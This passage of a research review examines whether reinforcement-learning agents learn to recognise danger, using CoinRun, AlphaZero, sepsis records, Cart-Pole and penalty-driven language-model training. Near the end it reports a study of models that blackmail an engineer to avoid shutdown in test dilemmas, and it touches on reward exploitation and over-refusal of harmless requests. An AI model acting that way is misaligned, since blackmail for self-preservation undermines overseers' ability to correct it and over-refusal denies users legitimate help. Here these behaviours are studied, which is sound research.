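Tetteh and Fleming did not measure advance warning on MetaDrive, the only place where catastrophes became less frequent, so their results don't rule out that CLIP anticipated collisions there. To find out, an experimenter could record CLIP's scores before each collision on MetaDrive Hard and compare the two sets of policies over equal distances driven. The experimenter could also replace the CLIP bonus with a constant of the same average size. If catastrophes fell by as much with the constant, the improvement would not depend on what the images showed.

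## Inspection of networks that learned hazards from reward

An agent can learn to recognise hazards without a proximity signal, and even without a penalty for failure. The clearest evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the game and examined its network.

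### A game that rewards only the coin

The CoinRun agent sees one small image of the screen at each step, and its only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. Hitting a hazard ends the attempt, so the agent loses its chance of the bonus, but there is no further penalty. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. With a discount factor of 0.999, this value is roughly the probability of reaching the coin, slightly reduced for delay. After about 2 billion training steps with PPO, the agent failed in 0.73 percent of 10,000 test levels.

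Hilton and colleagues examined a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the network's calculation, to find out what the value estimate depended on. They calculated how much each of the layer's outputs, called activations, contributed to the estimate, and grouped activations that tended to contribute together. Some groups responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the estimate and hazards usually lowered it.

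There were exceptions, such as an image in which the buzzsaw feature raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. *Understanding RL Vision* suggests that this happens when several features occur together. For example, if the value should rise by 2 points near the end of a level, where coins and long walls both appear, the network can add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The sign of a single contribution therefore does not reliably show whether the network treats an object as dangerous.

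A mistake by the network shows more clearly that its value responds to the appearance of a hazard. At one step, the value fell from 94 to 85 percent because the agent, crouching against a mottled background, looked like a buzzsaw. The value recovered at the next step. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the danger had not changed, and the fall came mainly from the agent's own image.

A value can fall before a real failure only if the network can detect the danger in time. In one failure the researchers analysed, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until the agent was in mid-air and could no longer avoid it. The network had no memory, so it could not account for a buzzsaw missing from the current image.

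The strongest test was to remove a hazard feature. Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that the activations for buzzsaws had no effect on it. In a separate version, they did the same for enemies moving left. They tested each network on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
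| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. The agent was therefore using this feature to avoid buzzsaws, since general damage to the network would have increased every kind of failure. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, which is unsurprising because enemies can change direction.

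The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed at them in 32.2 percent of levels, so the edit had about 39 percent of the effect of invisibility. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

### Why the variety of levels mattered

The game generated a new level for each attempt, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. To test the effect of this variety, Hilton and colleagues trained other agents on fixed sets of levels. Two researchers then judged whether the features in each network responded consistently to relevant objects. The table shows the average rating across both researchers and two training runs per set.

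| Levels used in training | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents did well on the levels they had trained on, but those trained on 100 levels failed more than a third of new ones. One such agent's value estimate rose smoothly during each attempt, apparently because the network had memorised how long each level took. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

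The ratings are less reliable than the completion rates because the two researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety leads to interpretable features, but they call this explanation "highly unproven".

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) reports a very different result from a small later experiment, in which a DQN trained on ten CoinRun levels for a million steps. Its reward stayed low, and maps of the image regions that influenced its output were diffuse and often centred on the wrong places. This agent had far fewer levels and about 2,000 times fewer steps than the one that learned to recognise buzzsaws. But PPO earned more reward with the same levels and number of steps, so the learning algorithm probably mattered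 too. The experiment used one game and one group of settings, so it is weak evidence about DQNs in general.

### Threats in a chess network

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself. Nobody gave it human games or told it which positions were dangerous. Its network estimates the result of the game from the current position and suggests moves, and a search program uses both to look ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the network had learned to represent human ideas such as threats and king safety.

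They used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a concept from a layer's activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\hat c = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_nz_n + b.$$

The researchers calculate the correct value of the concept $c$ for many positions, then choose the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that make the prediction $\hat c$ as accurate as possible. The chess network doesn't change. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the sum into a probability. If the probe predicts the concept well in new positions, researchers say they can decode the concept from that layer.

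McGrath and colleagues trained most probes on 100,000 positions. Each layer had 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to make each probe rely on only a few activations. They also trained probes on the board position itself and on random numbers, to check how much the network's calculation contributed.

One probe predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Its accuracy was high and increased from layer to layer. Another accurately predicted whether the opponent could capture the player's queen. Many concepts became easier to decode after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

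The probe for a general threat score was less accurate, and its accuracy peaked in an early layer, then fell sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, especially if researchers test only the last layer.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from six scores from another chess program. The difference in pieces became a useful predictor after about 16,000 training steps, and threats and king safety became useful after about 32,000. Before seeing these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games from different stages of training and also noticed that king safety improved after 32,000 steps.

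These results show that AlphaZero's value estimates came to vary with danger, but they don't identify the cause. A successful probe also doesn't prove that a network uses a concept. The board contains all the information about a checkmate threat, so a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate the threat itself. The activations might represent only something that usually accompanies the threat, such as an exposed king. Even if they do represent the threat, later layers might not use it.

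Changing the activations can help settle the matter, as the CoinRun edits did. McGrath and colleagues warn that such a change could also put a network into a state that never normally occurs and make its output meaningless. This seems not to have happened in CoinRun, since the agent kept its other abilities.

Later work on AlphaZero suggests that it evaluates danger differently from human players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a concept in the network that was negatively linked to king safety. In the example positions, AlphaZero advanced pawns that had protected its king, or left the king in the centre of the board. Training on game results does not penalize an agent for exposing its king when doing so improves its chance of winning.

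Newer studies have decoded other information about the future from agents trained on reward. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The probes predicted which squares the agent would later step onto and which way it would push the boxes. This supports the idea that an agent can represent future events without an explicit model of its world, but these events were the agent's own planned actions, not hazards.

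*Escaping Local Views* (2026) comes closer to finding a signal for hazard proximity. In a StarCraft-style battle, it examined agents whose networks had built-in slots for learned concepts. In one episode, the activation of one concept rose when an enemy was near and fell when the enemy moved away or died. Setting a different concept's activation to zero reduced the win rate from 100 percent to zero in ten test episodes, so the policy depended on at least some of the slots. An enemy is also a target, however, so a signal for its distance could help the agent attack as well as avoid danger.

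### Warnings from hospital records

Fatemi and colleagues applied their separate hazard value to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour periods, and 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

One network learned this value from deaths alone. A second received +1 when a patient recovered and 0 otherwise. Neither reward included any earlier sign of danger. Both networks took as input a summary of each patient's history produced by a third network. Deaths were rare, so two of the 64 transitions in every batch came from the last recorded moments of patients who died. This kept examples of failure in the training data, much as the fear model's danger buffer did.

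Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag for a patient when the median value over all 25 treatments was below −0.25 in the death network and below 0.75 in the recovery network. Among the test patients, flags became more frequent as death approached.

Two days before death, the method flagged 2.7 percent of the patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. One day before death, it identified more than 12 percent of these patients' treatments as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent. Of the patients who died, 32.6 percent had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors.

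The networks thus learned to recognise some at-risk patients from a reward given only at the end, but the early warnings missed most deaths. Even a low false-alarm rate matters here, because 2,660 patients in the test group survived and only 282 died. If the two-day percentages apply to the whole group, the method correctly flagged about eight patients and wrongly flagged about five.

A red flag also does not show that death was unavoidable. In the theory, a dead end has a value of −1, but a red flag requires only a value below −0.25, or an estimated risk of at least 25 percent under the median treatment. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating the flags as exact dead ends.

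Hospital records also make it hard to tell whether a treatment caused harm. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, so a network may give an aggressive treatment a low value because of who received it. The records don't show what would have happened under another treatment, and the networks had to extrapolate for combinations that doctors rarely tried. The recorded time of death could also be hours or days before biological death, for example when a patient asked to stop treatment, so some warnings may have predicted a decision to end care. The researchers did not test the method on another hospital's patients or ask doctors to judge its warnings.

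*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) gives a medical example of badly wrong learned values. An agent first copied a teacher that cured simulated tumours, then continued training with soft actor-critic. It ended up giving a constant low dose that controlled the tumour without curing it. In 96 percent of states along the teacher's successful course of treatment, the agent's value network rated the agent's own action above the curing one. Like the island DQN, the agent settled for a stable but poor outcome, and here the wrong ranking of actions directly explains the behaviour.

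### Whether learned values fall before a failure

A task with no goal except safety provides a cleaner test of values. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, trained a DQN on Cart-Pole with a reward of 1 for every safe step and 0 for a failure, which ended the episode. If the agent can stay safe forever, the correct value of a state is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If failure is certain within $k$ steps whatever the agent does, and $k$ is the smallest such number, the correct value is

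$$V^*(s) = \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a safe state has a value of 100 and a state ten steps from certain failure has a value of about 9.6. Correct values therefore fall abruptly when the agent loses its last chance to recover, then decline with each step towards failure. A threshold of 50 separates safe states from doomed ones if every doomed state leads to failure within about 68 steps.

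Tan and colleagues tested whether the learned values formed a reliable boundary. Hazard states had to have values below the threshold, and every state above it needed an action that kept the value from dropping too quickly. The standard DQN earned an average return of 493 out of 500, but its values met both conditions in only 48 percent of sampled states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this share to 75 percent, while the return rose only slightly, to 500.

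Part of the low score came from hazard states that the DQN could never visit, because each episode ended at the edge of the hazard. But the values also worked badly in practice. When the researchers let an agent act randomly and used the DQN's values to replace actions rated unsafe, it survived for an average of only 9.4 steps, compared with 21.3 when they used the limited output. An agent can therefore balance a pole almost perfectly even when its values are a poor guide to danger outside its usual behaviour.

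Training from more varied starting positions enlarged the region that the network rated as safe. Labelling hazard states with their correct value of 0 also made the boundary more reliable, but this requires the designer to know where the hazards are. In three walking-robot tasks, the researchers trained on recorded data instead. Data from random behaviour gave the best safety filter in two of them, beating data from experts. The test favoured the random data because it also used random actions, but expert recordings contain few situations in which a robot is about to fall.

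Later studies confirm that networks have trouble with steep changes in value. Honda and colleagues, whose racing-car network missed the drop in value just before a crash, also varied the time the car needed to recover from one. With a recovery of 640 steps, the value of driving on should have counted, at the moment of collision, for only 0.2 percent of its full amount, but the network trained on this target gave it 31 percent. With a recovery of 30 steps, the correct share was 74 percent and the network's was 80 percent. The network's estimate correctly fell when recovery took longer, but it greatly understated the loss of value from a serious crash.

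*Zero Collapse* (2026) found a more severe error in an auction task, where the reward jumps when a bid passes a threshold. Just above the threshold, the correct value jumped up but the value implied by the network dropped, so the network favoured the wrong side. The test covered only one training run, shortly before its policy collapsed, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

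Values can fall gradually before a failure when the training signal covers more than the failure itself. In *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), a network learned from pairs of short clips labelled by which clip was safer. The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the network learned from safety judgments rather than the agent's reward. In all nine tasks analysed, its values declined as a violation approached. On navigation tasks, a map of the values showed where hazards were, although nobody had marked them for the network. Haroon and Fleming attribute part of its success to generalisation, which spread information about rare violations to neighbouring states. In the island DQN, the same spreading may have lowered the values of safe cells.

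Measures from two recent papers could make such tests easier to compare. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compares the predicted values of successful and failing action sequences from the same starting point. It calls a model failure-insensitive if its predictions don't distinguish the two, even when both values are low. This would separate flattened values from values that are simply too high or too low. *RoboValue* (2026) checks whether a robot's estimated value peaks just before an error, falls during it and responds to attempts at recovery.

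### Conditions in the successful and failed cases

The successful networks differ from the island DQN in several ways at once.

| Case | Variety of experience | Signal for failure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | New level for each attempt | Loss of the coin reward | Removing a hazard feature caused collisions with that hazard |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Lost game, on the same scale as a win | Probes decoded threats |
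| Sepsis | Records of thousands of patients | Separate reward of −1 for death | Low values preceded some deaths |
| Cart-Pole | Varied starting positions | End of safety rewards | Good balance, unreliable values |
| Island, image only | Four layouts | Heavy penalty, combined with the goal reward | Flattened Q-values |

No single study varies all these conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A separate reward for hazards was apparently not necessary, since the CoinRun agent learned to recognise hazards from a reward for the coin alone. It was apparently not sufficient either, since the Cart-Pole agent learned unreliable values from a reward based only on safety.

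Variety has better support, because Hilton and colleagues directly changed the number of training levels. The island DQN trained on four layouts, far fewer than the 10,000 levels CoinRun agents needed before they began to do well on new ones. The games differ too much for that number to apply to the island, but training the DQN on thousands of random layouts would be a useful test.

CoinRun's lack of a penalty may also have mattered. An agent earns nothing whether it waits near the start or runs into a buzzsaw, so any chance of reaching the coin makes an attempt worthwhile. On the island, failing earned less reward than staying near the start, so the reward could have discouraged the agent from getting the experience it needed, even though the reward contained information about the hazard.

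CoinRun is therefore strong evidence that reward alone can teach an agent to recognise danger, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn this safely. If levels took 200 steps on average, 2 billion steps would cover 10 million attempts. Even at the trained agent's failure rate, about 73,000 of those attempts would fail, and an untrained agent fails far more often.

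## Language-model training with penalties

Researchers often train a language model from a single score for each answer, so a penalty for a wrong or harmful answer resembles the robot's penalty for entering the water. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader gives each one a score $r_i$. The program then calculates how far each score lies above or below the group's average:

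$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes every part of an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. A further term, the KL penalty, discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour. Like most such methods, GRPO adjusts the policy directly and learns no Q-values, so experiments with it can show what a model learns from scalar penalties but not whether Q-values flatten.

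### When answering beats abstaining

A language model can avoid every error by saying that it doesn't know, much as the island robot avoids the water by staying near the start. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0. If the model would be right with probability $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda,$$

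which is above 0 only if $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The robot faced the same condition for heading out, with a goal reward of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda$.

With $\lambda = 4.5$, the threshold for answering is about 0.82. If the model gets a question right 95 percent of the time, the expected score for answering is $0.95 - 4.5 \times 0.05 = 0.725$, so it should answer. At 70 percent, the expected score is $0.70 - 1.35 = -0.65$, so it should abstain. *TIAR* (2026) points out that with $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 0.5 however hard the training questions are.

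### How shared parameters can silence a model

Training may never reach this policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a model that first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and training adjusts $v$. If each question has its own $v$, training changes it at the rate

$$\dot v = \sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big],$$

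where $v_0$ is the starting value and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor $\sigma'(v)$ equals the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining.

Each $v$ settles where the bracket is zero. With $\beta = 0.01$, $v$ ends 72.5 above its starting value for the 95 percent question and 65 below it for the 70 percent question, so the model correctly learns to answer the first and abstain on the second.

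A language model has no separate parameter for each question, so an update on one question also affects others. In one experiment, Che and colleagues mixed 80 percent hard questions, which the model got right 15 to 35 percent of the time, with 20 percent easy ones, which it got right at least 90 percent of the time. At accuracies of 25 and 95 percent, answering is worth −3.125 and 0.725 points, which averages −2.355 over the mixture. If all questions share one $v$, training lowers it, and the model stops answering the easy questions too. The proof also covers a model that has a bounded signal of how easy each question is. The model can learn to give this signal more weight, but too slowly to prevent the collapse.

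The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original behaviour, but $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies the penalty's effect as well as the reward's. Once the model answers with only a small probability $p$, this factor is about $p$, so both effects shrink as $p$ does. Then $v$ falls at a rate proportional to $p$, and $p$ falls at a rate proportional to $p^2$. As a result, $p$ declines in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, and each halving of $p$ takes twice as long as the one before.

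Che and colleagues prove that the average reward follows the same law, up to logarithmic factors, for a long but limited period. The reward starts below 0 because of the wrong answers and rises towards 0 as the model stops answering, so a designer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement.

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's $A_i$ is −2.65 whether the penalty is 4.5 or 1, and a single right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, the threshold for answering moves to 0.5 whatever $\lambda$ the designer chose. If all eight responses are abstentions, every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the scores. This happens in 99.2 percent of groups when the model answers with a probability of 0.001.

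### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5, an open language model, on trivia questions. They used the mixture of hard and easy questions, the 0.82 threshold and a method that does not divide by the standard deviation. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter version, they measured the model's probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training. The median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so the drop was not due to lost knowledge.

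They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, changing nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is direct evidence that penalties in some situations can suppress worthwhile behaviour in others through shared parameters. The island experiment has no comparable control.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter version started with a median probability of only about 0.56 of answering easy questions, and it also collapsed within ten updates. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 updates, then recovered and ended with a median of 1.0. The collapse is not always permanent, but a designer might stop training long before the recovery.

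The researchers made collapse likely by choosing a mixture on which answering everything loses points. They also restricted the model's first output to a choice between answering and refusing, so the results may not apply to models that phrase refusals freely.

Che and colleagues' repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and a small added component reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the score is

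$$2Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2.$$

The system withholds answers only after training, and only if their confidence is below the threshold. The last term pushes the confidence $c$ towards the true probability $q$ with a force of $2(q-c)$, which is zero only when $c=q$.

The first term removes an incentive for the model to get worse at hard questions. Without it, a model whose confidence is accurate gets an average score of $1 - q(1-q)$, which rises from 0.76 to 0.84 as $q$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With the term, the average score falls from 1.56 to 1.24.

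The share of easy questions the smaller model would answer rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and its accuracy also improved. For the larger model, the share reached 98 percent. The repaired training still uses one number per answer, so the scalar reward did not cause the original training to fail. As with the fear model, training keeps updating the estimate of danger whatever the agent later does with it.

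### The same reward with different results

Other experiments used the reward of 1, 0 and −1 without a collapse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1, another open model, with GRPO. On average across four sets of questions, wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 percent, while right answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. When abstentions scored −1, the same as wrong answers, the model was wrong 63.3 percent of the time.

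Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *KARL* when they trained the same Llama model with this reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The share of right answers fell by almost four percentage points, and the model abstained on every question when trained with the smallest batches. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earned an above-average reward in those groups.

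Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because answering every question may not have lost points on its training data. Gao and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Before training, their model got 38.7 percent of questions right and abstained on 6.0 percent, so even if it had correctly answered the questions it skipped, its accuracy would have been below the 50 percent threshold. But this doesn't explain why larger batches prevented total abstention.

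Gao and colleagues' own method bases the reward on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

| Training of Llama on NaturalQuestions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
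| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 if right, 0 if abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL with penalties on all questions from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL with no penalties in the first stage | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The runs in the last three rows ended training with the same reward and differed only in how training began. Penalties on every question from the start left the model more cautious and less often right. Without any penalties in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the reward later had no abstentions to reinforce. This is good evidence that the timing of a penalty affects what a model learns, though it comes from one model and one set of training questions.

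The best policy for a reward is also a poor guide to what training produces. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a right answer and an admission of uncertainty both earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so always abstaining would earn the maximum. After training, the model abstained on only 55.2 percent of the questions in one test and 27.5 percent in another, and lost less than 15 percent of its accuracy. According to the paper, this happened because keeping confident answers and replacing doubtful ones with abstentions required the smallest change in behaviour.

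### Penalties that add up

Several small penalties may together have the same effect as a large one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social-media posts about news articles. Good posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. The model lost points for repeating the prompt, repeating itself, writing similar posts, using certain patterns or writing nothing. It began to copy its instructions and other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans attribute this to penalties that outweighed the rewards, and they cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent to restore the balance.

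The explanation is plausible but the evidence is weak. It comes from informal observations of a very small model, and Krishnan and Evans left tests of the individual components to future work. They also reworded the instructions, which could have reduced the copying by itself. Their figures are inconsistent because they give −0.85 as the largest combined penalty both before and after the reduction. They recommend keeping combined penalties below half of the typical reward, but 0.85 is more than the highest typical reward.

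In an earlier run, all eight posts in each group had become identical after about 100 updates and contained only the article's title and link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model learned to produce identical posts because these stop learning. But equal scores don't change the model, so they can explain why it kept producing identical posts, not why it started.

### More detailed feedback

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per answer, and on average only about 0.08 bits when failures are as rare as one in 100. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore train models with written critiques, which they remove at test time. One of their methods teaches the model to write on its first attempt what it would write after reading a critique, and another teaches it to predict the critique.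 *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) also argues that reducing a critique to a number discards useful information. Both papers concern language-model training in general, so they leave open whether critiques teach a model about danger better than penalties do.

Studies of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, come closer to testing this. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model that reasons in writing before it answers. On harmful requests, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations and the final answer for being safe. When they applied the sum of the two scores to the whole text, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Training was stable when each score applied only to its own part of the text.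 This improvement came from changing where the scores applied, without any verbal feedback, much as redistributing the penalty for a stopped drive helped the highway agent.

A graded score can also work better than training a model simply to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. A safe but unhelpful refusal might score $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, a safe general explanation $1 \times 0.7 = 0.7$, and dangerous instructions 0. Compared with a similar OpenAI model trained to comply or refuse, their model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe on other requests, and more helpful. Besides the reward, the two models also differed in the example answers they were first trained to imitate.

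### Cases, reasons and documents

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what kind of training stops Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments trained the model to imitate text and used no reward.

| Training material | Signal | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
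|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | Text | 22% → 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | Text | 22% → about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | Text | 22% → about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Text | 65% → 19% (blackmail only) |
| Harmful requests with added tools and more varied instructions | Reward | Somewhat faster improvement than without them |

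In the first two experiments, the model imitated responses that all avoided the unethical option, so the large difference between the experiments' results suggests that the explanations helped. To get these explanations, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions about its values, which they removed before training. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its principles.

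Training on advice reduced misbehaviour in separate automated audits, but training on dilemmas similar to the test did not. The advice contained only 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), compared with about 85 million in the largest set of dilemmas. Training on the documents and stories also improved the results of a separate audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These audits cover a limited range of situations, so they can't rule out misbehaviour elsewhere.

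The experiment with added tools bears most directly on learning from reward. The user's requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them, yet the model improved faster on the test dilemmas. This fits the finding from CoinRun that varied training levels help an agent handle new ones.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of text, and did not compare penalising misbehaviour with explaining why it is wrong. They mention that reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but give no figures. They also warn that their methods cannot replace good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.
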